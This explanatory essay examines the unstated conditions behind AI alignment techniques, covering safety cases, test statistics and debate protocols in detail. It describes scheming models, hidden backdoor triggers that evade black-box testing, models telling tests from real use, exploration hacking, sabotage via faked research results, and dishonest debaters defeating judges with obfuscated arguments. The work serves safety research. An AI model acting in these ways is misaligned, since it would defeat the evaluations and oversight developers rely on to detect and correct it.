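# The unverified assumptions behind AI alignment techniques

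## What a technique's condition is and three ways to check it

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some alignment techniques shape a system's behaviour during training, and others check the result. Any of them can fail without a visible sign. A test can find no problem in a dangerous system, and a training method can reward a false answer that its human judges believed. A technique's *condition* is something that must be true for its output to be correct, whether or not anyone has stated it. Conditions are facts about the system, its judges or the setting in which it will be used, and the technique usually cannot establish them by itself.

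### Training, testing and the five techniques

These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build them in stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares it for use, largely through reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a score called the reward and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from people saying which outputs they prefer or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Deployment is the use of the finished system for real work, inside or outside the company that built it.

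An automatic check needs *ground truth*, a correct answer known independently of the method being tested. Ground truth is available for a sum but usually not for a judgement about which research plan is wisest. To get ground truth about flaws, researchers sometimes deliberately train a *model organism*, a model with a known flaw, and test whether a method can find the flaw. Good results of any kind may also fail to carry over because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used.

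Debate is a training technique for questions whose answers people cannot judge without help. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest argument will win.

In reward modelling, people compare or rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict their judgements. The reward model's scores then replace most human judgements as the reward for training another model.

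Probing uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these numbers, such as whether the model is lying.

A control protocol is a set of safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, meant to keep outcomes acceptable even in the worst case, where the model is working against its developers.

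Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. Developers give the model tasks, grade its responses and infer from the grades how it will behave in use.

### Safety cases

Engineers outside AI have long used *safety cases* to set out what a conclusion about safety depends on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the format's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took up the format for advanced AI in 2024. It expected a case to combine experiments with conceptual and mathematical arguments, and to count it as evidence if a motivated "red team", people whose job is to break the safeguards, failed to do so. It judged that nobody could yet write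 a full case for models much more advanced than those available then.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines the three main parts of a common notation for safety cases. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is data of any kind that supports a claim. Arguments are the inferences that connect evidence to claims, or claims to one another. An argument may break a claim into sub-claims (decomposition), replace it with a similar claim that is easier to assess (substitution), or support it directly with data (evidence incorporation).

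Barrett and colleagues work through an invented example. A developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim breaks down into three activities: monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency shutdown. Even if each is fast enough, the claim follows only with the added statement that the three run in sequence with no delay between them. Such a statement is called a *warrant*, or side-claim. The evidence for the shutdown is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and it also needs a warrant, which is that the test represents real conditions.

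The notation can also record doubts, called *defeaters*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the record of a ten-day shutdown. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as an unreliable test log. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, without disputing either one. For example, the test may have gone well, but staff under real pressure may not follow the protocol.

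Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases sometimes attach evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. This matters because the missing argument would include the warrant, which usually contains the technique's condition. A more recent trial case for a coding agent, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), includes warrants specifically to state what each step depends on.

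### Finding a condition that nobody has written down

The same procedure works on any technique, with or without a full safety case. The first step is to write down the output in the narrowest terms, such as "the grader marked none of these responses as harmful". The second is to write down the conclusion that people draw from it, such as "the model will rarely do harm in use". The third is to ask what could be false while the output stayed the same, and each answer is a condition.

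We can make the question precise by comparing how likely the output is if the model is safe with how likely it is if the model is dangerous. If the two probabilities are equal, the output should not change anyone's mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary red teams. The first breaks through in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe models and 10% of those against safe ones. A failed campaign therefore has a 10% chance of occurring if the model is unsafe and a 90% chance if it is safe, so a failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. The second team breaks through 90% of the time against both kinds. It fails against unsafe models as rarely as the first team does, but its failure provides no information about whether a model is safe, because it is equally likely in either case.

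Google DeepMind made a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that it had done poorly on tests of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months. The review found missing warrants (reasons why the evidence supports a claim) and unresolved defeaters (possible reasons a claim is wrong). It also found that the argument relied heavily on the condition that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so.

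The reviewers' counter-example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update, without anyone hiding anything, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The test results for Gemini could therefore be entirely right and severe harm still be possible in this way. The outage was an accident, however, and a deliberately harmful change might be easier or harder to get past the same checks. The reviewers' other example, a 2012 trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case is still enough to show that the condition needed an argument, and the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

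An earlier essay, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022), lists six background assumptions of ordinary science and engineering that may break for very powerful AI, including that researchers can safely try, fail and try again. Shimi was less worried that people would disagree with the list than that their work would be guided by these assumptions without their ever considering them.

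### A worked example: 3,000 tests and no failures

Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 test prompts and finds no harmful response. How often might it still fail? If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the *rule of three* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 tests the limit is 0.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes how medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that never appeared in a small trial. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe.

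A model that fails on at most 0.1% of queries could still be expected to fail up to 1,000 times in a million queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that "safe" models would in many cases produce harmful outputs at deployment scale, even when those outputs are too rare to show up in ordinary tests.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion about real use also depends on three conditions. A clean result looks the same whether or not they hold.

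The tests must be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others, so 3,000 prompts may carry much less information than 3,000 independent trials. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 3,000 tests then carry about as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 0.19%. With 25 prompts per template and the same ρ, the limit is about 0.34%. Kaur cautions that this is a first approximation, but better methods also raise the limit.

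Kaur also found the problem in a published document. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a plain refusal. About half of the samples for one of those four prompts went wrong, so five samples from one prompt are not five independent tests.

Checking independence mostly means looking at how the test set was made and counting its families. The size of ρ is harder to estimate, because a run with no failures gives no information about how failures cluster, so the estimate has to come from other models that do fail. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports such data for 34 models that answered clinical questions. Dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions, and more than half of the models made such errors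 on each of the 15 worst.

The tests must also be drawn from the situations in which the model will be used. Kaur shows why with a simple construction in which all of a model's failures lie in one region of possible inputs, which the tests almost never sample but users enter all the time. The model can then pass every test while its failure rate in use is arbitrarily close to 100%. Without some further reason to link tests to use, 3,000 passes put no limit on that rate. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes this link as an implicit assumption of current practice, which relies heavily on such testing.

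The check here is to compare the test with real use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from actual users. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another and less than 0.06 against the users' queries. This is only limited evidence that the sets are unrealistic, because they imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. Conditions of use matter as well as wording. In the clinical study, giving the models clean evidence along with the questions cut the average rate of dangerous errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, so a developer who tested only with that evidence would badly underestimate the risk to users who ask without it. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, and comparing prompts would not reveal this.

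Finally, the grader must recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial recorded none. A test run with no recorded failures needs the same check. If a grader catches only half of all harmful responses, a clean run that limits the rate of failures it can catch to 0.1% limits the true rate only to 0.2%. If it misses one type of harm altogether, the run provides no evidence about how often that type occurs. The measured rate also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, while the broadest also counts every failure to refuse and all gibberish. Experts can check the grader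 by labelling a sample by hand, or the developer can mix in responses already known to be harmful and count how many it catches, but both methods need ground truth.

### Arguable, indirectly testable, uncheckable

When experts can label the outputs, a developer only needs to test the grader directly. Many conditions in alignment cannot be tested this way, and they fall into three classes according to what researchers can do instead.

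A condition is *arguable* if people with relevant expertise can support it with reasons, but no experiment settles it. For example, before a product is released, there are no user queries to compare with its test prompts. People who know the intended customers can still give reasons to expect the queries to resemble the prompts, and others can dispute those reasons.

A condition is *indirectly testable* if researchers must test it in a substitute setting and generalise from the result. For example, a grader may have to judge work too difficult for any expert to mark. Researchers can test the grader on easier work that has ground truth, or on a model organism with a planted flaw. Success there is evidence for the condition, but relying on it requires a second condition, that what held in the substitute setting also holds in the case of interest.

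A condition is *uncheckable* if no known argument or test can tell us whether it holds. One candidate is the condition that a model has no hidden trigger, meaning an input feature that is rare in tests but common in use and that sets off harmful behaviour. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs, and doesn't know the trigger, gets almost the same results from a model with a trigger as from a safe one. Methods that look inside the network might tell the two models apart, so whether a condition is uncheckable depends on the tools available.

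Conditions therefore change class as methods improve. For now, researchers can only argue about whether test prompts resemble real attackers' requests because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of those requests exists. With such a collection, they could measure the resemblance, and Kaur would rather see one built than see the existing test sets enlarged. Conditions can also become harder to check. If models come to produce work that no expert can mark, researchers will be able to test a grader only by proxy, even if they could once test it directly.

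An uncheckable condition may well hold. If it fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the technique no longer gives a reason to believe it. For example, a model can be safe even if the test that cleared it was worthless. Assuming a condition openly can also be respectable. Shimi points out that most guarantees in cryptography assume an attacker with limited computing power. Shimi calls it "not an argument, just a wish" when people pick a limit because it makes a proof work and then persuade themselves that it will hold.

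How much an unchecked condition matters depends on what happens when it fails. If a grader misses harmful responses, it gives false reassurance, so safety depends on the grader catching them. If it flags harmless responses, it wastes time and may hold back a good model, but it doesn't lead anyone to believe that a dangerous model is safe. Avoiding false alarms is therefore a condition only of usefulness. This distinction is easy to miss in more complex techniques. For example, one version of debate works only if small changes in the probabilities of an argument's parts barely change its conclusion, a property called *stability*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that when stability fails, this version gives no answer rather than a false one.

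## Debate: whether true answers have arguments that debaters can defend

Training by debate rewards true answers only if a debater can defend them. This might fail if a true answer has no argument that survives attack, or if a false answer has one that no opponent can refute. Theorists have looked for debate rules that prevent both problems, but each set of rules they have found requires the questions and the debaters to meet certain conditions.

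### Recursive debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In its recursive form, one debater answers a question and breaks the case for its answer into smaller claims. The opponent picks a claim to dispute, the first debater breaks that claim down further, and this repeats until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human judge to decide. Each round examines only one of the claims, so the judge can settle the question without reading the whole case.

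*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns the wrong value, and the writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

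The 2018 paper measured the benefit with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Its judge works in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is far larger than the class the judge could handle alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge also has very little to read. In its protocol, one debater writes down the result of every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that does not follow. For a calculation of s elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for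 about a million steps.

Both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the faulty step in a false argument. A real debater may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters and the judges, mostly on physics problems. In these experiments, a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

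Suppose, for example, that the debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes that nobody has revealed. Both debaters quickly learn from the Miller–Rabin test that the number is composite, but the test does not produce the factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime anyway. It divides the possible smaller factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor.

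Nine of these claims are true and one is false. The honest debater knows this, but to identify the false one it would need to know roughly where the factor lies, and a debater that could do this at every round would have factored the number. If factoring is as hard as RSA encryption assumes, the honest debater can only guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones. After five rounds, the honest debater has one chance in 100,000 of having guessed correctly every time. If it has guessed wrong even once, the judge checks the last claim, finds it true and rewards the false answer.

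Barnes and Christiano use a similar example and doubt that it would defeat debate by itself. The honest side can present a short proof that the primality test works, and a judge could learn to distrust an argument that amounts to an enormous search. The physics debates worried them more because the false arguments in them looked like the true ones. A debater could build a false argument by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, arguing that it supports the answer, and repeating the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to make the false answer easy to defend.

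Honest arguments in these debates were also long, and a mistake in any one of many steps could undermine them. The researchers partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had more than 20 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. When one debater insists that a long argument is sound and the other insists that it has a flaw somewhere, the judge cannot easily tell which of them is honest. A judge who rejected all such arguments would reject many true answers.

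One way to avoid this problem is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires the first debater to write out its complete argument in a form that a human could check at any point. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. In the software example, however, the author would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works before the review began, and the work grows with the length of the whole argument.

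### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the recursion, but their opponent only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. They therefore call the opponent the estimator and the other debater the prover.

1. The prover gives its answer. The estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes, and a random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns a very small reward if the draw matches its answer.
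2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into subclaims, which a fixed rule, such as majority vote, will combine into an answer.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability in turn, taking into account the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. A random draw fixes each answer.
4. The rule combines the drawn answers. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's payoff is always the opposite of the prover's.
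5. The prover chooses one subclaim, normally the one where it thinks the estimator is furthest from the truth, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the question.
6. At the bottom level a human judges the remaining claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of the combined answer.

The prover's reward at level k is

r^k × a × (m − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability, m is the combined answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and a is +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high and 0 otherwise. Suppose the estimator first gives a 30% chance that a drug works, then gives probabilities for the individual studies that together imply 90%. A prover that called 30% too low gains 0.6 on average, multiplied by r^k. Because r is less than 1 and k falls to 0, the stakes rise as the debate goes on. With r = 1/4 and five levels, agreement at the start is worth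 1/4,096 of a point, the first consistency check is worth at most 1/1,024, and the human verdict is worth up to 1 point.

The obfuscated argument about primes now fails. The estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, and it chooses its conditional probabilities so that exactly one range always contains one. For example, if the first nine draws find no factor, it gives the tenth range a 100% chance of containing one. The combined answer is then always "composite", which agrees with the estimator's opening estimate, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. To gain later, the prover would have to name a range where 90% is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and it cannot do that better than chance without knowing something about the factor.

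### Provability and stability

An estimator that may express doubt about everything can also resist a true answer by assigning slightly too low probabilities to many correct subclaims, so that no single estimate is wrong enough to penalize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need two conditions to guarantee that an honest prover wins.

*Provability* is about what the prover knows. Take questions x from the distribution on which the developers train. A way of breaking them down is provable with probability 1 − γ if the developers' class of possible models contains a single prover for which

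Pr[the prover is right about x and about every claim in the tree below x] ≥ 1 − γ

Debaters can know the answer to the main question without being able to defend it. In the prime-number example, both know that the number is composite, but neither could tell whether the subclaims about ranges are true.

*Stability* is about how the parts of an argument support the conclusion. Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and M the rule that combines them. The rule is ρ-stable at this point if, for every e and for every way of drawing random answers z in which each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e,

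Pr[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρe

The parameter ρ therefore limits how much errors can grow on the way from the parts to the conclusion.

In the paper's example, a drug counts as effective if most studies favour it, and two thirds of them do. With twelve studies, eight of them favourable, the conclusion changes only if at least two of the eight are wrong, since six out of twelve is not a majority. In the worst case, the eight form four pairs, and the estimator gets both studies in each pair wrong with probability e, but never more than one pair at a time. No study is then wrong with probability greater than e, but the conclusion is wrong with probability 4e, so ρ is 4. If the estimator is off by 5 percentage points on each favourable study, for example, it can be off by 20 points on the drug.

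An argument that needs every one of its q subclaims to be true has ρ = q. With a thousand subclaims, an estimator could assign each a 99.9% probability of being true and still assign the whole argument a probability of zero. The honest prover, who knows that all thousand are true, could show an error of only 0.1 percentage points in any one estimate for a subclaim.

The first version of the paper, in 2025, defined stability wrongly, so its main theorem failed. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition and repaired the theorem. The older definition limited the error in each probability given the answers already drawn, while the new one limits each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong. In the drug example, once the first study in a pair is wrong, the second is certain to be wrong too. The older definition would therefore have excluded this estimator, even though the debate's rules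 allow errors to come in pairs.

### What the theorems guarantee

One half of the main theorem, *completeness*, guarantees that where both conditions hold, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful, where d is the number of levels. The rewards are set so that the estimator gains nothing by hiding an error. Set r to 1/ρ, and suppose the estimator is off by e on a claim at level k. If its probabilities for the subclaims are accurate, it loses r^k × e for the inconsistency. To avoid that loss, it must be off by at least e/ρ on some subclaim, because the argument is stable. The prover then picks that subclaim, and the stakes in the next round are ρ times higher, so the estimator loses at least as much as before. At the bottom level, the human verdict exposes any remaining error. By misstating its opening probability, the estimator could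 have gained at most r^(d+1) × e, which is less than this loss.

*Soundness* is the guarantee against dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a tolerance. The proof constructs this estimator by starting with arbitrary probabilities and repeatedly adjusting them to defeat any test by which the prover could distinguish them from the truth. The number of adjustments is limited, so the estimator does not grow too large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure "cannot be run", because each adjustment uses the correct answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it.

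Together, the two halves give a theorem about *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy knowing that the other will respond as well as it can. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, then in every such equilibrium the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

The 5 comes from adding up what can go wrong. Write S for ρ^(d+1), and let w be the share of questions that the prover gets wrong. By soundness, its payoff is at most (1 − w)/S plus the tolerance η. Honest play would pay at least (1 − 2ε)/S. The 2ε is there because either condition may fail, and on those few questions an honest prover could lose up to a whole point. The theorem also lets each player fall short of its best play by a small amount α. The prover has no worthwhile reason to switch to honesty only if

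w ≤ 2ε + Sη + 2Sα

With η equal to ε/S and α smaller than that, the right-hand side is less than 5ε.

For example, if ρ is 4, the depth is 5 and ε is 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the prover is right on more than 95% of questions. S is then 4⁶, or 4,096, so provability and stability can each fail on at most 0.01/4,096 of the questions, about 2.4 in a million. The tolerance η must be equally small, and the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 1/η², which is about 1.7 × 10¹¹. Each additional level of depth divides the permitted failure rate by 4 and multiplies this factor by 16.

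The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, because the estimator has to represent every combination of answers. Twelve subclaims multiply the bound by at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. This is true in theory, because the extra effort grows only modestly with the length of the question when ρ, the depth and the number of subclaims stay fixed. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might do well with far less, but the theorem guarantees nothing about an estimator small enough to build today.

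The 95% is also an average over the training questions. The theorem therefore allows a prover that is right about nearly everything but wrong about one important type of question, if that type makes up less than 5% of the training questions.

### Why stability matters for usefulness and not for safety

Soundness does not depend on stability or provability. Even if a dishonest prover breaks a question into many fragile subclaims that nobody can answer, the theorem still provides an estimator that limits the prover's payoff. An honest prover whose only argument is fragile also receives a low payoff, so debate fails to reward some true answers.

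This protection works only if developers act on the payoffs. When the conditions fail, honest play may earn no higher a reward than lying, and a prover trained on those rewards can end up giving wrong answers. If the estimator is good enough, that prover's average payoff will then be lower than the 1/ρ^(d+1) that honest play would earn had the conditions held. Developers who measure the shortfall can decline to use the prover. In the example above, though, the difference between a prover that is always right and one that is always wrong is only 1/4,096 of a point per debate, so detecting it would take many debates.

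Attempts to make arguments more stable can also put safety back in doubt. The 2025 version of the paper proposed replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, so that no single mistake would matter much. This works if the pieces are independent. If ten studies all rely on the same faulty dataset, the vote will be stable but wrong, and the debate will reward that answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol does not check for independence, and that safety depends on independence whenever developers use this method. Someone who understands the evidence has to judge whether the pieces are likely to share errors.

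### Newer protocols and theory

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The opponent then computes the argument's stability parameter, and if it is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same computation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human checks the final subclaim.

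In the drug example, the opponent picks one of the eight supposedly favourable studies at random. If the drug does not have a majority behind it, at least two of the eight claims are false, so the opponent has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. Over five levels of similar arguments, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,070 debates, each needing one human judgement, would therefore have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Checking everything would mean judging 12⁵, or nearly 249,000, claims. Fragile arguments need far more debates. If a prover says that exactly 50 out of 99 studies are favourable, one error overturns the majority, so ρ is 50 and the chance of catching the lie over five levels could be as low as 1 in 50⁵, or less than 1 in 300 million.

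Li and colleagues strengthen the earlier guarantee in two ways. It now holds for each individual question, which addresses the worry that errors could be concentrated in one type of question. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the other debater does, so the result no longer depends on an estimator fitted to one prover. The opponent does not need to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. But the honest prover must still be able to answer every subclaim and have a stable argument.

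They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not inspect. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements to decide reliably whether an argument of this kind is correct. Under this assumption, better rules would therefore not remove the limit that stability places on debate.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, separately reach a similar condition without using debate. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and replace the pair with a single untrusted prover. Their judge spot-checks a small number of the human answers that a calculation relies on. This works if the calculation is *robust*, meaning that its result doesn't change if a small fraction of those answers are wrong. In the version that needs the fewest checks, a calculation that tolerates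 errors in 1% of the answers needs on the order of a hundred. Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness implies a low stability parameter. Chen and colleagues also need the whole calculation to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can work out their argument as they go. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement where people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can overturn is of little use.

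Analyses of all these protocols have assumed that the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Their debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers the debaters propose before they learn.

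In one example, a prover and an opponent debate the same question repeatedly. The prover can give either of two answers and open with either of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the correct verdict whatever the opponent replies, while with the weak one the verdict matches the reply. A prover with the right answer and the strong argument would win every round, so an opponent that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer one reply to another and may always agree. A prover that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time, then wins every round and never corrects itself. If the opponent's score counts only the rounds it could have won, it has a reason to object, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 however long the series.

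That change of scoring does not always help. In another example, the opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers. So the earlier theorems establish that a winning honest strategy exists, but they do not show that debaters will learn it.

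### Which conditions experts can argue for

The theorems require correct proofs rather than experiments, but the faulty definition of stability shows that proofs need checking too. Even a correct proof doesn't establish whether a real question meets a theorem's conditions, and the answer will vary by subject.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent computes the stability of a particular argument during the debate, but nobody can compute whether a true answer has any stable argument at all. If a prover fails to produce one, there may be none, or the prover may have missed it. People can still argue about whether this condition holds, and those best placed to do so know how conclusions in their field depend on evidence. Medical researchers already drop studies from a meta-analysis one at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds, so they have good grounds for saying which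 of their conclusions are stable. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step does, which makes ρ as large as the number of steps, although mathematicians can use a proof checker instead of a debate. Software is somewhere in between, because one bad line can break a program, but a good set of tests may support the claim that it works even if no single test is decisive.

Provability is harder to argue for because it concerns what a model knows. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence comes from experience with many similar cases. A model trained on vast amounts of data may know many answers this way, and debate would give it no way to defend them.

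Developers can also test provability indirectly, by taking questions for which they have ground truth about every subclaim, measuring how often the model gets all of them right, and then arguing that it would do as well on questions without ground truth. But the theorem requires that provability fail on no more than 2.4 questions in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million independent test questions with no failures. With twelve subclaims per step and five levels, each question would have nearly 249,000 claims at the bottom of its tree.

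## Debate: whether judges are reliable and training reaches honest play

Debate training can reward the wrong side even when a debater can defend an argument for the true answer. Judges must also be right about the claims that reach them, and training must find the honest strategy instead of settling on a worse one. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on both conditions.

### A safety case for an automated researcher

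The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. To prevent this, the developers train the agent by debate and keep training it during use.

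Buhl and colleagues need four claims to conclude that the agent is safe:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other way of playing.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

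The last claim is about the safeguards around the agent, and the other three are about debate itself.

Developers cannot check claim 2 by marking the agent's answers, because debate is meant for questions that people cannot mark. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with M, an ideal computation too large for anyone to run. M includes every argument and counterargument at every level, and a human judge, or a model imitating one, rules on every line of argument. A real debate follows only one line. Buhl and colleagues compare it to a single game of Go, which follows only one of the possible sequences of moves but is still evidence about who the better player is.

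Claim 2 then requires debate to give nearly the same answers as M, which is a matter for mathematical proof, and M's answers to be true, which is only a hypothesis. M might miss truths that have no step-by-step argument. More worryingly, M might accept a false conclusion because a debater uses a word in two senses. In an argument that a program is "secure", the word could mean "passed its tests" in one branch and "cannot be broken into" in another. A judge who sees only one branch would find nothing wrong. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not penalize this change of meaning.

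The sketch has a box for each piece of evidence, and Buhl and colleagues left two of them blank. One is for evidence of stability, which they were not yet sure how to provide. The other is for evidence that *exploration hacking* is the main way training could miss the equilibrium, a claim they call "mostly a hunch". In exploration hacking, a model avoids well-rewarded behaviour during training so that training does not reinforce it. Another box describes evidence that the agent is not exploration hacking, but they do not know how to obtain it. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

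The argument for claim 3 relies on continued training. Debates assess every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results, so training can correct new kinds of error as they appear. Each finished paper also goes through several debates, and the company uses it only if it survives all of them. If a false paper has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each debate and the debates are independent, its chance of surviving five is 1 in 100,000. But if it survives because the judges share a misconception, it may survive all five. Retraining has the same weakness, because the same judges supply the rewards.

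### How often human judges may be wrong

Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates. Systematic mistakes do not, and debaters can learn to exploit them. Since nobody expects judges to be free of systematic error, theorists have considered a weaker condition, which allows errors in unknown places as long as they are rare:

Pr[human judgement is wrong about x] ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

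A rule called "Bob rejection", after the usual name for the opponent in a debate, uses this condition. The opponent first specifies a set of questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the judge answers a question in that set, the opponent may replace the answer. If a false claim depends on questions that humans answer wrongly, the opponent can put those questions in the set and correct the answers. The opponent can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so an honest prover needs an argument that still holds when the answers in any such set are changed. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument of this kind.

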